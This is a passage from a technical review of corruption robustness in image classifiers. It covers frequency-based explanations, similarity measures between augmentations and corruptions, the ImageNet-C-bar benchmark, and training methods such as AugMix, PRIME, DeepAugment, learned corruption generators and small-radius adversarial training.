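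This suggests that noise training teaches a network to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, and fog and low contrast disturb those patterns. To test this more directly, Yin and colleagues trained networks behind a fixed filter. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies and forces the network to use broad patterns, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures, with results for corrupted pictures averaged over the five severities.

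| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian-noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 53.7% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 91.6% | 62.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 47.4% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 90.6% | 74.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 78.1% |

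Much like noise training, the low-pass filter improved accuracy on noise, pixelation and blur and lowered it on fog and contrast. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy everywhere, but by only 1.9 points on fog compared with 14.0 on shot noise. On ImageNet, a high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered it on noise.

Defocus blur fits this explanation less well. It removes high frequencies, and the low-pass filter helped with it, but noise training lowered accuracy on it by 0.9 points. A network that has learned to tolerate extra fine detail may still depend on the detail that blur removes.

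### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If only frequency mattered, training a network on any disturbance with the same spectrum as fog would prepare it for fog. Yin and colleagues tested this by training a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with "fog noise", which they made by adding together random waves whose typical strengths matched those of fog at severity 3.

| Training | Fog severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
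|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| With fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The training made the network more robust to single low-frequency waves, but it lowered accuracy on fog at every severity, including the one the noise matched.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore fine detail (high frequencies) but not broad patterns (low frequencies), because most of a photograph's content is in the low frequencies. In their filtering experiments, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

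The averaged spectrum also leaves out information that may matter. It gives the strength of each wave but not how the waves line up or relate to the picture. For example, reducing contrast always subtracts a faint copy of the picture, whereas random noise with the same spectrum adds unrelated patterns. A network could learn to handle one and still fail on the other.

### Later tests of the frequency account

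Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found little transfer between blur and noise. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another, on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Fine-tuning on strong blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3% but made almost no difference on noisy ones. Fine-tuning on noise also made almost no difference to accuracy on blurred pictures.

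Gao and colleagues call blur a low-frequency corruption and noise a high-frequency one, and so present the result as a failure to transfer between frequencies. A blurred picture consists mostly of low frequencies, but the change blur makes is largely high-frequency. By that measure the two corruptions are alike, and some transfer would be expected. On CIFAR-10, noise training had raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 79.1%. The new test used only 1,000 pictures, so it could have missed a difference of a point or two, but probably not a difference of six points.

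Training a network to rely more on low frequencies doesn't necessarily improve its average robustness much either. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) added a training penalty for this purpose. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose only from 68.33% to 68.60%, mostly because of better accuracy on blurred images, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. They measured each network's reliance on high or low frequencies as its accuracy on filtered pictures divided by its accuracy on unfiltered ones, and compared this with its accuracy on corrupted pictures, sketches, adversarial examples and other tests. Neither measure was enough to predict how well a network would generalise overall, but to their surprise, networks that relied more on high frequencies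 tended to generalise better.

These results count against a simple rule that low-frequency networks are more robust. They are less of a problem for the original claim, which concerns the pattern of gains and losses across corruptions. A network can improve on noise and get worse on fog while its average stays the same.

### Measuring similarity between transformations

Mintun and colleagues proposed more generally that training on a transformation helps with a corruption if the two look alike, whatever their frequencies. They measured this similarity by comparing how transformations change the features of a trained network.

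They started with a CIFAR-10 network that had seen only ordinary cropped and mirrored pictures. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the values in its last hidden layer for picture $x$. They represented a transformation $t$ by the average shift it causes in these values,

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big],$$

over a fixed sample of 100 pictures. Two transformations are similar if their shifts are close together, even if they change quite different pixels.

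An augmentation method produces many different transformations, so they also needed a distance between a whole method and a corruption. The obvious choice is the distance between the two average shifts. Mintun and colleagues instead used the minimal sample distance, which takes the one sampled augmentation that comes closest to the average corruption:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\|\, f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \,\big\|.$$

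Here $p_a$ and $p_c$ are the distributions of augmentations and corruptions, and $\mathbb{A}$ is a sample of 100,000 augmentations.

In an invented example with two features, impulse noise always shifts the features by $(10, 0)$ and motion blur by $(0, 10)$. If training uses each half the time, the average augmentation is at $(5, 5)$, about 7.1 away from impulse noise. If only 1% of the training pictures have impulse noise and the rest have motion blur, the average moves to $(0.1, 9.9)$ and the distance grows to 14.0. The minimal sample distance is zero in both cases, because a sample of 100,000 will include impulse noise.

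Mintun and colleagues trained networks on such mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of training pictures with impulse noise was close to zero, as the minimal sample distance would predict. They suggest that a few similar examples are enough because large networks can learn from rare ones.

### Results for 512 augmentation schemes

They then tested the measure on $2^9 = 512$ augmentation schemes, one for each possible subset of nine common transformations (five geometric and four that change colour). Each scheme applied its transformations one after another or overlaid several transformed copies of the picture. For each scheme, they measured the distance to every CIFAR-10-C corruption and the error of a network trained with it.

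The table gives the rank correlation between distance and error. A value of 1 would mean that schemes closer to a corruption always had lower error on it, and 0 would mean there was no relation.

| Family | Rank correlation between distance and error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 0.76, shot 0.83, impulse 0.90 |
| Blur | Defocus 0.83, glass 0.69, motion 0.86, zoom 0.77 |
| Weather | Snow 0.65, frost 0.66, fog 0.68, brightness 0.27 |
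| Digital | Contrast 0.66, elastic 0.77, pixelation 0.35, JPEG 0.33 |

The correlation was above 0.6 for all of the 15 corruptions except brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their features may represent brightness badly because it is a single property that varies a lot from picture to picture. Features from a different type of network gave similar results.

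Similarity may not explain all of this correlation, because a scheme with more transformations produces a wider range of images and could also train a better network for unrelated reasons. But individual transformations had specific effects. Solarising pictures, which inverts their brightest tones, brought schemes closer to impulse noise, since both create stray bright pixels. Shifting pictures sideways brought schemes closer to motion blur. Neither transformation brought schemes much closer to the other corruption.

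Published augmentation methods followed the same general trend. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of a picture, was close to the noise corruptions and to glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels and so resembles noise more than blur. That resemblance would help explain why Gaussian-noise training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 24 points on glass blur but not on defocus blur. Fog was again an exception. It had a correlation of 0.68 across the 512 schemes, but distance did not predict error on fog for AutoAugment, a learned mixture of transformations.

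In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues kept the network's learned parameters fixed and changed only the averages and variances it uses to rescale its internal signals, to match the augmented pictures. Distance still predicted error, though less well, so some of the transfer may come from matching simple statistics rather than learning new features.

### The cost of adding dissimilar augmentations

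A developer who doesn't know the corruption type wants to train on many kinds of transformations, but each kind added makes the useful ones rarer. Mintun and colleagues measured this effect with AugMix, which blends randomly transformed copies of a picture. They drew 100,000 AugMix transformations, ranked them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on small fixed subsets.

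About 1,000 random transformations were enough to match the full method, which normally uses five million. With only the closest transformations, about 100 were enough to beat the full method, though by only one point. Using only the most distant ones lowered performance by about five points. Whether training included a similar transformation mattered much more than how often it appeared.

This result supports using broad augmentation when the corruption is unknown. It also fits the success of all-but-one training, in which the missing corruption usually resembled one of the others. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment avoided the trade-off of noise training, with 94.6% accuracy on fog and 95.3% on contrast, even after they removed its brightness and contrast transformations.

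### ImageNet-C-bar

If similarity explains robustness, a method may do well on a benchmark just because its augmentations resemble the test corruptions, even if none match exactly. Mintun and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C), from corruptions unlike those in the first.

They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten severities that a person could still see through. Choosing the most distant ones would have favoured extreme damage, so they controlled for difficulty. They drew 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions and allowed only sets on which an ordinary network's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. For each set, they calculated

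$$d = \mathbb{E}_{c \in \text{new}}\Big[\min_{c' \in \text{ImageNet-C}} \|\bar f(c) - \bar f(c')\|\Big],$$

where $\bar f(c)$ is the average feature shift of corruption $c$. The minimum ensures that a new corruption counts as distant only if it is far from every old one. The benchmark consists of the ten corruptions that contributed most to this distance, including checkerboards, concentric waves, sparkles and the distortion of light passing through water. Mintun and colleagues fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

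The ordinary network had an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. The next table shows how much each method reduced these errors, and the last column shows how much of the improvement remained on the new set.

| Method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on ImageNet-C-bar | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures repainted in artistic styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
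| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| ANT (Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise) | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix looked equally good on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept nearly five times as much of its improvement. The two noise-based methods kept less of their improvement than the broader mixtures of transformations did. The reductions for ANT and both versions of DeepAugment are less exact because those results came from published networks with different training settings.

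Five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation were not consistently worse on the new set than on ImageNet-C. A vision transformer had an error of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on the new set, while a network pretrained on a huge collection of loosely labelled pictures had 38.1% and 39.2%. The new set is therefore not uniformly harder for robust networks.

The averages for the new set still depend heavily on a few corruptions. Every method reduced the error on "blue noise", which scatters dark pixels over the picture. It closely resembles impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues think their measure may have misclassified it as dissimilar. AutoAugment also did well on checkerboards, perhaps because its geometric transformations leave blank areas. Without these two corruptions, the average error would be 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and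 54.3% for AugMix. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error by 31 points on waves of a single frequency but by only about two on inverse sparkles.

Mintun and colleagues also note that the four extra corruptions supplied for validation with ImageNet-C are similar to its test corruptions. A developer who tunes a method on them learns little about how it will handle unfamiliar corruptions.

Newer methods have larger gains on both kinds of corruption, but they still gain less on dissimilar corruptions. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combined generated pictures, artistic styles, random transformations and types of noise absent from the tests. On CIFAR-100, their best combination raised accuracy on the standard corruptions from 48.1% to 73.0%, a gain of 24.9 points. On the dissimilar set, accuracy rose from 46.7%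 to 62.6%, a gain of 15.9 points, which is 64% of the gain on the standard corruptions.

Some of the methods that Siedel and colleagues used for comparison instead gained more on the dissimilar corruptions than on the standard ones. On CIFAR-100, Random Erasing, which blanks out part of each training picture, gained only 0.7 points on the standard corruptions but 5.7 on the dissimilar ones. Mixup and CutMix, which combine pairs of pictures, together gained 4.9 and 11.4. The CIFAR version of the dissimilar set includes lines and checkerboards that hide parts of the picture, much as Random Erasing does. A corruption can differ greatly from those in ImageNet-C and still resemble an augmentation used in training, so this set too can overestimate how well a method will handle new corruptions.

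### The overlapping score

Similarity of features is an indirect guide to transfer. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* measures transfer itself by training on each of two corruptions and testing on the other. The paper first divides a network's accuracy on corruption $c$ by its accuracy on clean pictures, which gives the robustness score $R_c = A_c / A_{\text{clean}}$. If $m_1$ has trained on corruption $c_1$, $m_2$ on $c_2$ and a standard network on neither, the overlapping score is

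$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}.$$

The score averages one fraction for each direction, where each fraction is the share of the gap that training on the other corruption recovers. The score is 1 if the corruptions are the same and 0 if training on neither helps with the other.

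The average can hide a difference between the two directions. Suppose the standard network has a robustness score of 0.50 on both noise and blur, and each specialist scores 0.90 on its own corruption. If the noise specialist scores 0.60 on blur, it recovers 25% of the blur specialist's gain. If the blur specialist scores 0.45 on noise, its share of the noise specialist's gain is −12.5%. The overlapping score is only 0.06, although training on noise would help a developer who expected blur. And since negative averages count as zero, the score cannot distinguish unrelated corruptions from those where training on one harms accuracy on the other, such as noise and fog.

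On ImageNet-C, the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped substantially, and two network designs gave very similar results. All of these corruptions damage fine detail, which agrees with the frequency account. The overlap also means that the benchmark counts similar abilities several times. The table compares published robust networks on the eight corruptions with the most overlap and on the seven others, with errors scaled so that AlexNet's is 100. The last two columns show new corruptions that overlapped with none of the 15. "Border" covers the edges of the picture with a single shade, and "obstruction" covers a square inside it.

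| Network | Noise, blur and pixelation | The seven others | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four networks improved more on the overlapping corruptions. Three of them were worse than the ordinary network on both new corruptions, and the two with the largest gains on noise and blur did worst. A covered lens is a realistic problem for a camera, and a developer choosing a network by its ImageNet-C score would have picked one that handles it worse.

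Robustness learned from a single corruption can still carry over to many others. In *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (2024), a network trained on zoom blur had a lower average error on the CIFAR-100 corruptions than one trained with the paper's own general-purpose method. The zoom-blur network was less accurate on clean images and on the brightness corruption.

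### Predicting robustness without the corruption

Frequency spectra, minimal sample distances and overlapping scores all require examples of the corruption, so a developer who does not know the type cannot compute them. These measures can help a developer who does know the type choose a substitute for it in training, or help researchers build a varied benchmark.

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) propose a way to predict robustness without using the corruption. They argue that an augmentation should produce some images very close to the original. A network that classifies all of these nearby images correctly should also keep a low loss when its parameters change slightly, which they link to better performance on new distributions.

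Their experiments support only part of this. On CIFAR-100, DeepAugment and StyleAug (another method that changes artistic style) produced almost no pictures close to the original, and both raised the error on corrupted pictures. Three other methods did produce close pictures and lowered the error, but among those three, a larger share of close pictures did not mean a larger drop in error. AugMix produced 2.0% of its pictures within a distance of 0.1 and lowered the error by 16.4 points. PixMix, which mixes in patterns such as fractals, produced only 0.1% within that distance but lowered the error by 23.9 points. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment had almost equal shares of close pictures, but AugMix lowered the error by 0.03 points and DeepAugment by 12.7.

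Yoo and Yoon's bound on the error under a new distribution includes a term for how much that distribution differs from the original training distribution, and augmentation does not reduce this term. Like Ben-David and colleagues' bound, it is therefore nearly useless when corrupted pictures are easy to tell from clean ones.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, also use only ordinary pictures. They examine the cloud of points that each class forms in a network's last hidden layer, and find that networks whose clouds spread over fewer dimensions tend to do worse on new data. Their main tests use new classes, such as applying a CIFAR-10 network's features to CIFAR-100, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to corruptions.

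A network's internal signals on unlabelled corrupted pictures can indicate how badly it is doing. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) measures how far a corruption moves these signals across the network's layers. Over the 75 combinations of type and severity in ImageNet-C, this drift had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the error. Part of this correlation arises because severe corruptions cause both more drift and more errors. Within a single severity, the ordinary correlation was between 0.52 and 0.69. The severity-adjusted correlation is uncertain because there are only 15 corruption types, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.77. The drift identifies which corruptions are hard for a given network, but not which training would help with them.

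Even when the corruption type is known, the strength of the corruption used in training matters. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) varied the level of corruption separately in training and testing, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best training level was about the same as the test level. When the test level is unknown, the paper recommends training at about 0.65.

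## Training methods that use or do without a model of the corruption

A developer who expects snow and has pictures of it can train a second network to add snow to any labelled picture. Without such pictures, the developer must choose training distortions on some other basis and hope that they resemble the corruption that occurs in use. Both approaches have several versions, which differ in accuracy and in the computation they require.

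### Learning to imitate a corruption

A short formula can add noise or reduce contrast, but no formula turns a sunny street into a snowy one, so Robey and colleagues learn the change from examples. They collect a set of clean pictures and a set of corrupted ones. The pictures don't need labels, and the two sets don't need to show the same scenes. They use both sets to train a generator $G(x,z)$, which takes a clean picture $x$ and a few numbers $z$ and returns a corrupted version of $x$. Different values of $z$ give different results, such as a dusting of snow or a blizzard. Eight numbers were enough for $z$, even with ImageNet pictures.

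Over many clean pictures and random values of $z$, the generator's outputs should have the same distribution as the real corrupted pictures. A generator could meet this condition and still turn a stop sign into a snowy speed-limit sign. MUNIT, the image-translation method that Robey and colleagues mostly use, discourages this. Its encoder splits a picture into a code for its content and a code for its conditions, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from the same content code and a new $z$.

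The generator's output may still be unrealistic, and the classifier's accuracy depends on its quality. In one experiment, Robey and colleagues saved the generator at several points in its training and trained a classifier with each version. After ten steps the generator produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it was about as accurate as one with ordinary training. Accuracy rose as the generator improved.

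### Random, worst-of-k and gradient search

Training then minimises the loss under the most harmful $z$ in a permitted set $Z$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{z \in Z} \ell(\theta; G(x,z), y)\Big].$$

If $G(x,z) = x + z$ and $z$ is small, this is ordinary adversarial training. With a learned generator, the search covers different kinds of snowfall instead of small changes to pixels. Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so Robey and colleagues propose three approximations, all of which also include the loss on the clean picture.

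| Method | Choice of $z$ | Main extra work per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based data augmentation (MDA) | Random | One generator call for each copy |
| Model-based robust training (MRT) | The most harmful of $k$ random draws | $k$ generator calls and loss calculations |
| Model-based adversarial training (MAT) | $T$ small steps in the direction that raises the loss | $T$ gradient calculations through both networks |

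The original version of MRT draws a $z$ for every image in a batch, adds up the losses, and repeats this $k$ times. It then keeps the set of draws with the highest total loss, rather than the worst draw for each image. Because totals over many images vary little from set to set, this version is closer to random augmentation than its description suggests.

A harder search does not always produce a better classifier. On images of house numbers with a change in brightness, ten gradient steps gave 75.7% accuracy and a single step gave 81.9%. Increasing the draws in MRT from 1 to 20, however, raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.2%.

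Ordinary training with labelled signs in light snow had reached 60.9% accuracy on the blizzard pictures. Robey and colleagues tested MRT on the same pictures, and it reached 70.7%. Only MRT's generator used the light-snow pictures, without their labels, while the classifier trained on labelled clean signs and generated copies of them. At the same severity, MRT raised accuracy from 66.9% to 74.8% in rain and from 47.5% to 70.1% in haze. A generator can add many variations of snow to every clean sign, which may help the classifier more than a fixed set of labelled snowy signs.

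A generator can also help with pictures unlike those it was trained on. On a set of snowy signs, ordinary training reached 52.0% accuracy, while MDA reached 74.5% with a generator trained on traffic signs and 62.2% with one trained on ImageNet pictures. The ImageNet generator gave a little under half the gain of the traffic-sign generator. Developers can apply two generators one after the other to prepare for corruptions that occur together. On pictures with both low contrast and fog, this raised accuracy from 8.4% to 23.2%, although no training picture had both.

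On ImageNet-C, MDA improved accuracy by 9 to 26 points on five corruptions, using a generator that had learned each corruption from other object classes. In the same experiment, AugMix scored about 1% or less on three of the corruptions, below the 2% expected from guessing among the 50 classes. A fault in the set-up is more likely than a real failure of that size, so MDA's large lead over AugMix in this experiment is weak evidence that it is the better method.

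### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, start from the observation that a network trained on a fixed distortion tends to memorise that distortion. They expect a network to cope better with unfamiliar corruptions if its training distortions keep changing. Applying many operations in a row would give variety but soon make a picture unrecognisable, so AugMix blends several short chains:

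1. Choose one to three random operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of tones, and apply them one after another at random strengths.
2. Repeat this from the original picture until there are three distorted versions.
3. Average the three versions with random weights that sum to one.
4. Blend the average with the original in a random proportion.
5. Repeat the whole procedure to make a second augmented picture.

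The network then gives class probabilities $p_0$ for the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the augmented pictures. The loss is

$$\ell(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The weight $\lambda$ scales the second term, the consistency loss, which is zero when all three answers agree. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "stop sign" a probability of 90% for the original and one copy but 30% for the other copy. The average $M$ then gives "stop sign" a probability of 70%, and the three divergences average about 0.19. The label enters the loss only through the original picture, and the augmented copies train the network to keep its answer stable.

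In AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues left out noise, blur and operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, because these would overlap with the test corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, random chains of operations alone lowered one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%, so most of the benefit came from varying and mixing the distortions. On ImageNet, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4% and slightly reduced its error on clean images.

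### DeepAugment and PRIME

AugMix can only produce distortions that its list of operations allows. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which uses neural networks to produce more varied distortions. It passes each clean picture through a network that normally compresses or sharpens pictures, and randomly alters that network's weights and internal signals on the way, for example by setting some of them to zero or reversing their sign. The output still shows the same object but with distortions that nobody designed individually. Hendrycks and colleagues made one distorted copy of the dataset with each of two such networks and trained the classifier on both copies together with the clean pictures. The method also works with untrained networks.

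Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, wanted a method whose parts are easier to understand. They assume that most corruptions are combinations of smooth changes to a picture's frequencies, geometry and colours, and they define one random transformation for each:

- A random filter adds to each pixel a randomly weighted sum of the pixels around it.
- A random displacement field shifts parts of the picture by different amounts and leaves the borders in place.
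- A random colour curve replaces each pixel value $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, by $x + \sum_n \beta_n \sin(\pi n x)$, with random coefficients $\beta_n$. The sine terms vanish at 0 and 1, so pure black and pure white stay as they are.

For each type of transformation, Modas and colleagues fix the typical strength and smoothness, then choose the maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out one that meets these conditions. They do this to assume as little as possible beyond smoothness when the future corruption is unknown. They still chose the strengths by eye, making them as large as they could without hiding the object. The program applies the transformations in short chains and blends the results with the original image, as AugMix does.

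The next table compares the methods, with all values in per cent. The CIFAR-10 networks are ResNet-18s and the ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet clean | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 74.0 | 76.1 | 38.1 |
| AugMix | 95.2 | 88.6 | 77.5 | 48.3 |
| DeepAugment | – | – | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| PRIME | 94.2 | 89.8 | 77.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | – | – | 75.8 | 58.1 |
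| DeepAugment with PRIME | – | – | 75.5 | 59.9 |

PRIME beat AugMix on ImageNet-C by 6.7 points, even though PRIME's ImageNet version had no consistency loss. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training with PRIME took only 1.27 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.20 times for AugMix. DeepAugment needs two large image-to-image networks to prepare distorted images before the classifier's training begins.

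None of these methods deliberately uses a test corruption, but some of their distortions may look like one. PRIME's displacement field resembles the elastic distortion in ImageNet-C, and its colour curves can change contrast and brightness, which AugMix avoids doing. Nobody can list what DeepAugment's damaged networks will produce. Some of the improvement on ImageNet-C may therefore come from training on distortions that resemble its corruptions. This would fit the earlier finding that AugMix and DeepAugment each lose about 40% of their improvement when tested on dissimilar corruptions.

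### Adversarial training with a very small radius

Adversarial training needs no list of distortions, because the network's own weaknesses determine which ones it trains on. Researchers had mostly concluded that it did not help with common corruptions. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) argue in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* that those researchers had used networks trained to resist attacks, with a permitted change $\varepsilon$ too large for common corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training reached 74.5% accuracy, while adversarial training reached 73.8% with the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel and 82.7% with 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. The larger limit lowers accuracy on clean pictures so much that accuracy on corrupted ones falls too.

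It is less clear why such small changes should prepare a network for fog or blur. Kireev and colleagues also trained with a limit of 0.1 on the length of the change, its $L_2$ norm, and reached 83.4%. The changes in CIFAR-10-C are at least ten times longer, so training never covers them. The researchers suggest that moving the nearest decision boundary away from a picture also tends to move the boundary away in other directions. This is plausible but still a conjecture for corruptions as varied as these.

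In a picture with $d$ values, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ nearly always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ moves it by about 2.8. Training on such noise lowers the average loss at that distance but does not guarantee a low loss closer to the picture. A network trained this way had a higher loss on both weaker and stronger noise than on noise near the training strength. Adversarial training avoids the problem at smaller distances because it limits the worst loss anywhere within its radius.

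A simpler method is to add Gaussian noise to only half of the training images. This raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, which is higher than adversarial training achieved. But that average includes accuracy on Gaussian noise, which the model saw in training.

Small-radius training takes only about twice as long as ordinary training, because finding each alteration takes a single gradient step. Its benefit has so far depended on the dataset. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy on corrupted pictures only from 47.5% to 48.4%, while training with noise on half of the pictures raised it to 55.2%. On CIFAR-10-C, both adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy on fog and contrast.

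Kireev and colleagues also developed a version that alters the network's internal signals as well as the pixels. It was mainly useful when combined with other methods. Adding it to AugMix without the consistency loss raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 52.3% to 54.8% on the ImageNet subset.

### A comparison in snow and rain

The studies of AugMix, DeepAugment and PRIME did not include learned generators, and Robey and colleagues' comparison with AugMix is unreliable. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches more carefully in *From Snow to Rain*. They trained classifiers on 19,610 clean images of traffic signs from the collection Robey and colleagues used, and tested them in simulated snow and rain at five severities. The model-based methods trained on generated snow or rain at severity 2 or severity 5. MRT used ten draws, and MAT used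 ten gradient steps.

The table gives accuracy at test severity 5, averaged over five training runs. The model-based networks in it trained at severity 5.

| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | Below 70% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training, limit 8/255 | Below 70% | 54.0% |
| AugMix | About 55% | 29.7% |
| MDA (random $z$) | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| MRT (worst of ten) | 76.2% | 59.5% |
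| MAT (gradient search) | 75.8% | 62.8% |

In snow, all three model-based methods did about equally well, so MDA is the natural choice because it needs the least computation. In rain, MAT was about five points better than training on clean pictures alone, while MDA and MRT were less than two points better, even though the generated rain matched the test rain in type and severity.

Training on lighter rain worked much better. At test severity 5, MDA reached 66.1% and MAT 70.2% when the generated rain had severity 2. This goes against the earlier finding that training works best when its corruption level matches the test's. Very heavy rain may hide so much of a sign that the generator cannot learn what to preserve, and the classifier would then train on pictures that no longer match their labels. The experiment did not test this explanation. Matching the severity did help in snow, where MRT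 was 2 to 3 points more accurate with training at severity 5 than at severity 2.

The model-based networks' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. In severity-5 snow, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 20 percentage points for these methods and more than 30 for the others. For AugMix in severity-5 rain, the gap was 54.6 points, so a car relying on the network's confidence would have had little sign that most of its answers were wrong.

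AugMix did much worse here than on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, possibly because the network, with only two convolutional layers and two further layers, was too small to learn from AugMix's varied distortions. Holland and Hamada found a similar reversal when they tested SharpDRO with a small network. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also replaced AugMix's consistency loss with ordinary classification losses on the clean and augmented pictures, but this probably explains little of the result. Removing the consistency loss had raised the error on CIFAR-10-C by only 1.9 points, while in heavy rain AugMix was 28.2 points below clean training.

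The type of corruption also matters. In an earlier study by the same group, AugMix was at least as accurate as the model-based methods on changes in brightness and contrast. Rotating a picture or reducing its tones, as AugMix does, does not reproduce the texture of snow or rain. The adversarial training in the comparison also used the limit of 8/255 that Kireev and colleagues had found unhelpful, so the results do not show how training with a smaller limit would perform.

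The experiment covers two simulated corruptions on images 32 pixels wide, and it tests the model-based methods on the corruption type they were trained to handle. Its results therefore show how much a good generator helps when the developer has correctly predicted the corruption type. Before choosing a generator over broad augmentation, a developer would also need to know how well a network trained on generated snow performs in rain, which the experiment does not test.

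### Protecting the first layers of a network

Two 2026 papers from one research group try to improve robustness by changing how a network's first layers train, without choosing a wider range of distortions. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how well simple classifiers could predict the correct label from layers at different depths of a ResNet-50. AugMix and Mixup reduced the damage from corruption in the deeper layers but made almost no difference in the first ones.

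Yang and colleagues then followed a smaller network as it trained on clean pictures. Early on, its first layers responded similarly to a clean picture and its corrupted copy. As training continued, the responses grew less similar, especially for severe corruptions. They conclude that the first layers become robust early and later lose that robustness as they adapt to clean pictures. One remedy they propose is to freeze the first layers early in training while the rest of the network continues to train. Another is to save the early weights, restore them later, and train those layers with a much lower learning rate.

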